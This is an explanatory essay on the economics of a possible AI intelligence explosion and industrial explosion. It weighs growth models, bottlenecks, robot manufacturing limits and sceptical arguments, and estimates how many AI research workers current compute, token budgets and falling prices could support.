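MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the new technology to start an "industrial explosion", in which robots mine materials, build factories and make more robots with little human help. They estimate that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months, based on how long factories and robots take to build today. Energy would not limit this growth for a long time, since the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now.

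Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides the process into three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers and make them more productive. Robots would then replace the workers in fully automatic factories, and very small machines might eventually replace the robots. The process would begin later than the intelligence explosion.

### Baumol's effect and weak links

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive. A string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory needs far fewer hours of work for each product. The musicians could take jobs in industry, so their pay must keep up with industrial wages, and concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. People spend a growing share of their income on whatever improves slowly. Since economic growth is an average weighted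 by spending, the slow sectors drag it down.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to individual tasks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft whose numbers they call preliminary. They compare the tasks in an economy to the links of a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another, but when it is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti mostly use a σ of 0.3.

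They ask what would happen if AI could do some tasks infinitely well and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of spending, output would be multiplied by:

(1/(1 − *s*))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Cognitive work that people could do remotely might be a third of the economy. An unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, raise it by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

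Some evidence suggests that σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, capital's share should have risen roughly in line with automation. But they measured automation by giving ChatGPT lists of tasks and asking it to judge how far machines had taken over each one in the past, a measurement they call "heroic". With σ at 0.3, they calculate that machines' productivity has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points.

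They then simulate the future under two assumptions about how fast machines will improve. If the whole economy continues its past pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second case, incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

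If AI could never do 5% of tasks but did the rest infinitely well, output would end up only about 3.6 times as high with σ at 0.3. After that, it could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include teaching a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the large gains will arrive late, because AI has to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up.

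Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. The two sides also disagree about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of 30% or more in 2040, based on much earlier automation than they expect. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but show that automating new tasks quickly enough can make up for them.

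Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, so the dispute is mostly about how soon that could happen and whether some tasks will always need people. Their simulations are based on machines that took over particular tasks, often after decades of separate engineering. An AI that could learn any job might remove many weak links at once, and we can't infer much from the history of tractors and computers about how fast it would spread. But people who assume such an AI are skipping most of the problem Jones and Tonetti describe.

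### Building enough robots

Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 AI worker is a computer, so it can't lay bricks or clean a hospital ward. Replacing physical labour also requires robots, which are much further behind. Epoch AI finds that researchers rarely show robots transferring what they have learned to new tasks, and that robots typically work three to ten times more slowly than people. Long hours make up for some of this. At those speeds, a robot working 20 hours a day does between two and nearly seven hours of human work.

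In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that the technical problems have been solved and ask how quickly factories could then produce the robots. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Marco Wang of Interact Analysis, a market research firm, puts the figure at more than 20,000 but says that only about 10% went into real-world use.

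In the main scenario, demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would first need factories, which take six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world currently makes enough of these gears for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, even if no other industry used any.

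Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Since billions of people do physical work, this would not replace human labour quickly. But if manufacturers made 10 million robots in one year and doubled production every year after, they would finish the billionth in the seventh year. Denain and Rivière also leave out the possibility of robots helping to build factories and other robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

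Robots would probably get cheaper too. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd puts the price of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 and notes that solar power has become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production. If robot prices fell at the same rate, ten doublings would bring them down to about $11,000. The shortage of robots looks more like a delay of several years than a permanent limit, provided robots learn to do the work.

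### Construction and regulation

Factories, power stations and chip plants take years to build, so output can't turn into new AI workers immediately. Erdil and Besiroglu tested how much this delay matters by spreading the effect of each investment over several years. Growth was only slightly slower, because the economy still compounds despite the delay. But the delay could make growth disappointing in the first few years.

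Regulation could do more to slow growth. Governments might restrict the training of advanced AI or forbid its use in some jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this could prevent explosive growth, but they think prevention would generally require lasting cooperation between countries. Any country that allowed AI workers could gain a great deal, and as training AI keeps getting cheaper, more developers would have to comply.

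That argument is strongest for rules about AI itself. Planning permission, environmental reviews and safety approvals already slow construction and medicine without any worldwide agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that countries willing to ignore environmental rules could pull ahead in an industrial explosion, which would put pressure on others to relax theirs. But building a factory still takes more than twice as long in most Western countries as in China.

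## The case for faster progress without an explosion

Today's sceptics generally accept that AI speeds up AI research, and many expect the effect to grow. They doubt that each speed-up will cause a larger one for long enough to count as an explosion. The oldest version of their case is about competition between firms, and the newest relies on data from inside AI companies.

### Many small innovations

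In 2008 Robin Hanson, the economist who had put AI into a growth model seven years earlier, debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky thought a single project could build an AI that improved itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours.

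Hanson disagreed because he thought most growth comes from a huge number of small innovations by many firms. A firm that finds one gains a little, and then other firms buy or copy the innovation, or come up with something similar. To get ahead of everyone else, a project would have to produce more of these innovations than the rest of the world combined.

His example was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose laboratory developed the mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its own tools to build better ones, and so keep improving at building them. Many of the tools were excellent, but the team never got far ahead of everyone else, and other companies turned its ideas into products.

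Hanson also believed that a mind's capability depends more on how much it knows than on a few deep insights about how to design it. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years entering everyday facts into a database by hand. If knowledge matters that much, a brilliant new design gives its inventor only a small lead.

Farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster than before, and Hanson thought another such jump might make it double every few weeks. But no single village or factory took over the world in the earlier jumps, and he expected the gains from the next one to spread too.

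Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left his team's brains unchanged, so most of the loop never improved. He also pointed out that humans can do many things chimpanzees can't, although human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains, only larger. Years later he cited the board game Go, in which AI went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, with a simpler design. However, few companies were competing to build Go programs, so there was more room for one to leap ahead.

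Language models partly support both men's views. They depend on enormous amounts of text, as Hanson's emphasis on knowledge would suggest, but they learn from it in months through a fairly simple method, without anyone typing in facts. Several companies have stayed close to the leader, which fits Hanson's view better. Automated research could change this, because a company could copy its best AI researcher without selling access to its rivals. Even if Hanson is right that no project would pull far ahead of the others, all could accelerate together.

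### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the acceleration itself. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

1. The general intelligence of AI systems will grow as they improve themselves.
2. This growth will accelerate.
3. It will continue until it causes a radical break in human history.

He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to the human level. But he disputes how fast intelligence would grow after that, and for how long.

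Advocates often imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

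Thorstad's second reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. AI researchers might be better at finding ideas, but they too would be left with the harder ones.

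He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Even without bottlenecks, progress faces physical and financial limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence may rise much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, exponentially more computing power has brought linear improvement at best. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

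In a well-known defence of the hypothesis, Chalmers argued that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He contrasted Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things.

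Bostrom defends the intelligence explosion by treating the rate at which AI improves as the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. He argues that effort could be high while difficulty stays low. Thorstad finds many of Bostrom's examples plausible, such as an AI that improves quickly after training on the entire Library of Congress. But the examples show only that a burst of progress could happen, and give no reason to expect it to continue.

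The newer models of an explosion already include Thorstad's second point, since β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. An explosion requires the workforce to grow fast enough to make up for this, and one of his own examples suggests that it might. From 1971 to 2014, chip capacity doubled about every two years, or about 21 times in total. The research effort needed to keep up this pace grew eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. This makes *r* roughly 5, still well above 1 despite the large fall in research productivity.

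Thorstad's point about computing power is also weaker against the argument from copies, because greater efficiency enlarges the workforce even if no copy becomes more intelligent. Progress then depends on how much the extra copies discover. But a larger workforce leads only to what Ord calls a labour explosion, so the argument doesn't support the prediction of vastly superior minds, which Thorstad doubts.

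Thorstad says diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond what we know now. Several years of AI progress within one year could be that kind of advance. His paper is therefore more convincing against growth by many orders of magnitude than against the shorter acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe.

Progress may keep accelerating without ever heading towards infinity. Ord shows that growth that reaches infinity at a particular date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. Much depends on how long each generation of AI systems takes to build. If each took at least a month, for instance, no more than twelve generations would fit into a year, however large each improvement was.

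### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology". They compared its importance to that of electricity and the internet, but expected its effects to take decades to unfold, because after a method is invented, companies have to build reliable products with it and people have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners had reorganised the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

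Some of these delays affect AI development too. Developers could demonstrate self-driving cars long before they could make them safe enough to carry passengers without a driver, which required experience on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research automatically means more progress. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers tend to concentrate on fashionable ideas.

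The usual reply is that automating AI research doesn't depend on slow customers, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research months before hospitals or banks do. For AI research, this answers the point about adoption fairly well, but not the point about experience, because a model trained only inside an AI company may still fail at work it wasn't trained on.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a version of this worry, in which AI would need millions of recordings of people doing every job, and collecting them would take years or decades. The paper finds no convincing case that a data shortage would stop progress from accelerating, but it expects shortages to slow an explosion.

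In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with some of the *AI 2027* team, who expect a rapid explosion. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can do, and that an AI with that ability would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagreed about how soon anyone could build such an AI and how quickly the rest of the world would let it take over real work.

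### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who predicted the fall in solar power prices, estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology and to do more and more of its own research, but he doubts that this would lead to an intelligence explosion without a major conceptual breakthrough.

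Loop strength measures how much of an improvement comes back as further improvement. Suppose better software makes AI 10% more productive. If the extra research then improves software by another 2%, the loop has a strength of 0.2. The next round adds 0.4%, the one after that adds 0.08%, and the total approaches 12.5%. At a strength of 0.1, the total would approach only about 11.1%. At a strength of 1, every round would add as much as the one before, and the loop could sustain itself. Naam estimates that today's loop has a strength between 0.1 and 0.2.

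His evidence includes OpenAI's figures on its own research. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, or roughly 0.1% more experiments for every 1% more tokens. If every other step in the loop turned each 1% gain into another 1% gain, this step alone would make the loop about ten times too weak to produce an explosion. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, because a company's chips limit how many it can run and better-chosen experiments may teach it more.

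Naam also cites the length of tasks that OpenAI's models can complete alone. On the company's research tasks, the models succeeded 80% of the time only on those that would take a person about 15 minutes or less. *AI 2027* had forecast tasks of about 11 hours by July 2026, 44 times as long. Naam acknowledges that the two figures cover different kinds of tasks, but thinks the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

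One uncertain input could make the estimate wrong, as METR (2026) shows with its own model. The model divides the overall feedback into separate effects, and the least certain is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. In a simple chain, the effects multiply, so if this one were five times larger than assumed, the whole loop would be five times stronger, enough to make a loop of strength 0.2 self-sustaining. METR lists several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but says it can't rule out a substantial one.

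A weak loop today could also become much stronger as AI takes over more of the research. In the model by Davidson and his co-authors, feedback grows in proportion to the share of tasks AI can do. If AI did a tenth of the tasks and *r* were 1.5, the loop's strength would be 0.15, well within Naam's range. With full automation, its strength would be 1.5, and progress would accelerate. To rule out an explosion, Naam needs evidence that the loop would stay weak even after AI does all of the research.

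In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that adding AI researchers helps far less than models of an intelligence explosion assume. In the best evidence he can find on large teams of AI agents, results improve at most with the logarithm of the number of agents, so each tenfold increase adds at most a fixed amount.

That would prevent a lasting acceleration. In the equation for software progress, every doubling of software quality makes further progress harder by a fixed factor, 2<sup>β</sup>. If a larger workforce only adds a fixed amount to the pace, the growing difficulty eventually outweighs that gain, even if β is small. Naam admits that the experiments are imperfect and too few. The experiments also measure how well today's agents work together on hard problems, which may be a poor guide to how better agents would perform when running thousands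 of separate experiments.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reaches a similar conclusion in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects models to become central to AI development, but thinks that as companies add more agents and computing power, more of the work will be repetitive or wasted. He thinks that in hindsight, progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

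The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, disagrees with Naam about what AI can learn to do. Naam accepts that AI can become superhuman in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research is one of these fields. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. A better learning method also tends to help with many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for images.

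Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, says the hard part is choosing a measure that AI can't score higher on without becoming generally more capable. Patel's examples show that useful measures exist, but not that an AI could keep raising its scores on them for years without finding shortcuts, or that it could tell when a new measure was needed.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, describes evidence for and against an explosion. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each step of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But METR guessed, from data that outsiders can't check, that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. Smith points out that even at the current rate of progress, AI would become superhuman in most fields within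 a fairly small number of years.

Naam calls his calibration tentative and says researchers need better data. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and writes that he "could well be next."

### Where the three camps disagree

Several factual disagreements separate people who expect an explosion in AI research, people who expect one in the whole economy, and people who expect neither.

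| Question | Explosion in AI research | Explosion in the whole economy | No explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does twice as much research effort achieve? | It more than doubles software quality on the same chips | It can achieve less, because investment also adds chips and machines | Too little to make up for ideas getting harder to find |
| Can AI learn to do all the work? | Yes, in AI research, where experiments give quick feedback | Yes, including physical work once robots are good enough | Important parts will need people for a long time |
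| How much do experiments, factories and adoption slow progress? | Not enough to stop the software loop | They delay growth, perhaps by years | They largely determine its speed |

They also disagree about how well today's data can be used to predict future progress. Naam considers the weak feedback he finds the best available guide. But if the feedback depends on how much of the research AI does, it could look weak until shortly before an explosion. With an *r* of 1.5, the loop's strength would be only 0.75 when AI did half of the tasks, and the loop would become self-sustaining at two-thirds.

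## How many AI workers the available computers could run

An intelligence explosion driven by copies needs a workforce far larger than the thousands of researchers the leading AI companies now employ. Aschenbrenner expected the equivalent of 100 million researchers by about 2027, and Amodei spoke of "millions" of copies. Checking such numbers requires dividing the work a company's chips can do in a day by the work one person does in a day. Outsiders can estimate the chips' output to within a factor of about ten, but they are much less sure how much of that output equals a day of human work.

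### Tokens in a working day

Epoch AI published its figure of 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5 in October 2025, after estimating it in two ways. One calculation starts with the chips. Epoch AI believed that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. After allowing for chips running well below their top speed, it estimated that they did about 10<sup>25</sup> calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion calculations to produce one token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

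The other calculation starts with customer use. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message took 4,000 tokens, and businesses connecting their own software to the model added another 25%, the total was about 20 trillion tokens a day. This estimate for OpenAI looks plausible because Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day.

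Converting tokens into a number of workers is harder. In its simplest method, Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens over eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of 80 million people. But this method counts a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a person would need, while on other tasks it may write pages of reasoning about something a person sees at once.

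Epoch AI therefore also looked at software tasks that METR had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the available computers could run 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

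Chan and colleagues use Epoch AI's method with rounder numbers. They assume that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a researcher's working day equals 500,000 tokens. This gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is off by about a factor of ten in either direction. Because the two estimates share a method, their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

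Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens is the average amount that models wrote per run on a benchmark of AI research tasks, where they worked for up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues don't compare the quality of the results with what a researcher would have achieved in a day. If the results were worse, the models would need more tokens to match the researcher, or might not be able to however many they used. Their range allows for ten times as many tokens, but not for work that the models couldn't do.

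METR's tasks are a better basis for a conversion because they allow a direct comparison with how long people take on the same work. But they are software tasks with clear goals, and eight separate one-hour tasks are easier than one day-long project. Token use can also increase without producing much more research, as in the OpenAI data that Naam cites.

### Comparing chips with brains

An older way of estimating the workforce compares chips with the human brain instead of counting tokens. If the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, the same guess Erdil and Besiroglu used, it does about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day. OpenAI's 10<sup>25</sup> daily calculations would then equal those of about 116,000 brains.

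Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and mistakenly says it is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. That estimate, 7 million, is only about 60 times as large as 116,000. The gap shrinks further if we count working days. A simulated brain that ran around the clock would do three eight-hour days of work every day, so 116,000 of them would equal about 350,000 digital workers, just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

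| Method | Supply per day | Needed for one worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought (Epoch AI) | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Timed software tasks (Epoch AI) | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| AI research benchmark (Chan and colleagues) | 10 trillion tokens | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |
| Human brain, running all day | 10<sup>25</sup> calculations | 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations | 116,000 |

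The methods give different answers because GPT-5 needs far less computation than this estimate assumes for the brain. If it wrote at the speed of human thought, it would do only about 1 to 5 trillion calculations a second, at least 200 times fewer than the estimate for the brain. Perhaps software needs fewer calculations than neurons do. But GPT-5 could not do everything a researcher does, and a system that could might need to be much larger or to think for much longer. The brain comparison is useful mainly as a warning that such a system could need far more computation than current models.

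### A million copies at fifty times human speed

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), published with the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts that by the end of 2027 the leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. This would take 6% of the company's computing power. If the copies worked around the clock, they would do as much thinking as 150 million people working eight hours a day.

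Dean's detailed table has lower numbers, with 600,000 copies in the last quarter of 2027, each producing 430 tokens a second. Together they would generate about 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 in 2025. The forecast therefore depends on each token becoming far more valuable, not on an enormous increase in the number of tokens.

Dean assumes that during 2027, better algorithms will shrink the best model from 10 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) to 2 trillion. In the forecast, the model's ability rises over the same months from that of an average human researcher to far beyond any human's. Progress that fast would already be an intelligence explosion. Dean acknowledges that this part of the forecast depends on the scenario's rapid progress, so it isn't independent evidence that the AI workforce would be large enough to start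 an intelligence explosion.

The forecast is more useful for its explanation of how a company can run fewer copies to make each one faster. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. One reading can serve many copies at once, so a company gets the most tokens in total by running as many copies as possible on each chip. But each copy then runs more slowly, because it has to wait while the chip serves the others.

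For a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 of the chips that Dean expects in 2027, the extremes are:

- 440,000 copies, each producing 45 tokens a second
- 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens a second

The fast copies run 30 times as quickly, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens, so a company can't have both the largest possible workforce and the fastest possible workers. Choosing speed would make sense if research consists mostly of steps that depend on earlier ones, as Yudkowsky suggested, and if extra copies add little.

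### Falling prices and rising bills

All of these estimates except the brain comparison assume that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job would cost about as much to run as existing models, or less. The evidence on prices appears mixed.

In 2025 Ben Cottier and others at Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Chan and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that an automated workforce could grow quickly. The highest rates probably overstate the long-run trend, because they come partly from the market's very early days and don't account for newer models using more tokens.

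Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues corrected for this in *The Price of Progress* (2025) by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price at the time. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Costs fell at a similar rate in software engineering, though there was much less data. These rates are for the models that offered the best performance for the money. Across all models, costs fell only about half as fast.

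They also found that the cost of running the most advanced models was rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year. New models were often larger, and they reasoned at greater length before answering. On a test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. Ord has raised a similar concern about AI agents, which work through many steps by themselves and cost more to run as their tasks get longer.

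Both trends can hold at once because a new ability is expensive when a developer first reaches it and then gets cheaper. The developer may first use a very large model that reasons for a long time. It can then train a smaller model to imitate the large one, or find a way to reach the answer in fewer steps. In the invented example below, every ability gets ten times cheaper each year, but each year's new ability starts out five times as expensive as the previous year's did.

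| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability new in year 1 | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| Ability new in year 2 | Out of reach | $50 | $5 |
| Ability new in year 3 | Out of reach | Out of reach | $250 |

A customer's bill rises from $10 to $250 if they always buy the newest ability, and falls from $10 to $0.10 if they need only the oldest. Doing a researcher's whole job would at first be a new ability, so the first AI copies that could do it would probably cost much more to run than the average current model.

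Prices across the whole market have fallen more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index that covers models of every quality and adjusts for capability, as statistical agencies adjust computer prices for faster processors. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). Almost all of this decline came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much per token as the old ones, rather than from companies cutting the prices of existing models. The index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

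Zhu couldn't establish that the price of a completed task fell. But this finding is weak because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman (2026) identified as the cheapest at their level, too few to test their finding that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

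The number of copies depends more on the cheapest model that can do the job than on the market average, because an AI company could choose that model for its own research. This favours the faster rates. But those rates depend on benchmark scores, and a cheap model may match an expensive one on a benchmark because its developer trained it on similar questions, yet still be a worse researcher. Zhu could check nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and six showed a pattern consistent with test questions having leaked into training data.

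Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, argues that models cost more per task because the tasks are longer, and that their cost relative to human labour hasn't increased. It finds that the best models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks they complete half the time. Epoch AI's rougher figures are consistent with this. An hour of a software engineer's work might cost $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same work for $1 to $10.

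If running models costs so much less than paying people, a company could pay for several attempts at each task and still save money. But if half of the attempts fail, the company has to identify which ones. This may cost almost nothing when the task has an automatic test, but checking the answer to an open-ended research question can take an expert longer than the model took to produce it. The 3% figure doesn't include that time.

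### Price cuts that add no copies

A fall in AI prices doesn't mean the same chips can run proportionally more copies. Some of the fall comes from better chips, and some from competition that forces companies to accept lower profits. Neither would add copies in a software intelligence explosion, because the number and quality of chips stay fixed and an AI company doesn't charge itself a profit.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate how much of the fall in the price of running AI models comes from better software. They looked only at models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep the price of running these close to its cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score by about a factor of three each year. This is close to the rate that Aschenbrenner and 80,000 Hours used.

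The hundredfold growth in the workforce that Chan and colleagues describe would take about two years at a ninefold improvement each year, and more than four years at a threefold improvement. Growth within months would need a rate near the top of Cottier's range, which includes gains from better hardware.

### If the first AI researcher is expensive

No one has measured how many tokens an AI would need to do all of a researcher's work, because no current model can do all of it. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees.

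If the first system that can do the job needs 100 times as much inference as Epoch AI assumed, the estimate of 7 million digital workers would fall to 70,000. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, many of whom aren't researchers, so 70,000 would still be a very large increase. At the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, though, the same adjustment would leave only 4,000 workers. They would be useful, but it is hard to see how they could suddenly make research many times faster.

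A workforce that starts small could still grow. If efficiency tripled every year and the number of chips stayed the same, making up for the hundredfold computing requirement would take a little over four years. OpenAI has recently been quadrupling its computing power every year. If that continued and all of the growth went to AI researchers, the two trends together would expand the workforce twelvefold a year, and making up the difference would take less than two years. Inference that needs a lot of computing power is therefore more likely to delay a large workforce than to prevent one. But extra chips would supply much of the growth during the delay, so software alone wouldn't be driving the explosion.

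### Customers, training and experiments

To have 7 million digital workers do research, OpenAI would have needed every chip it was using for inference in 2025. It was using those chips to answer billions of messages a day. A company pays for its chips with money from customers and investors, so it can't divert all the chips to research for long.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

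| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

Epoch AI estimated that 480,000 H100s could run 7 million digital workers, or about 15 per chip. At that ratio, these five developers could have run roughly 90 million if they had used all their chips for this.

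In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. Both companies used most of the computing power left after serving customers to build and test models, and AI researchers would have to compete with this work for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions the common assumption that a company would train an AI researcher on a large cluster of chips and then run millions of copies on the same cluster. A company that wanted to keep improving its AI would also need those chips to train the next model.

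Dean's forecast shows how a company racing to automate its research might divide its computing power. The figures for 2024 are estimates for OpenAI:

| Use | 2024 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring the AI systems | 2% | 4% |

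Dean calls these numbers a best guess, and those for 2024 may be wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing power that year went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. But Dean's reason for keeping the share for AI researchers at 6% applies to any company. More researchers would leave fewer chips for testing their ideas, and the company would already have more researchers than experiments for them to run.

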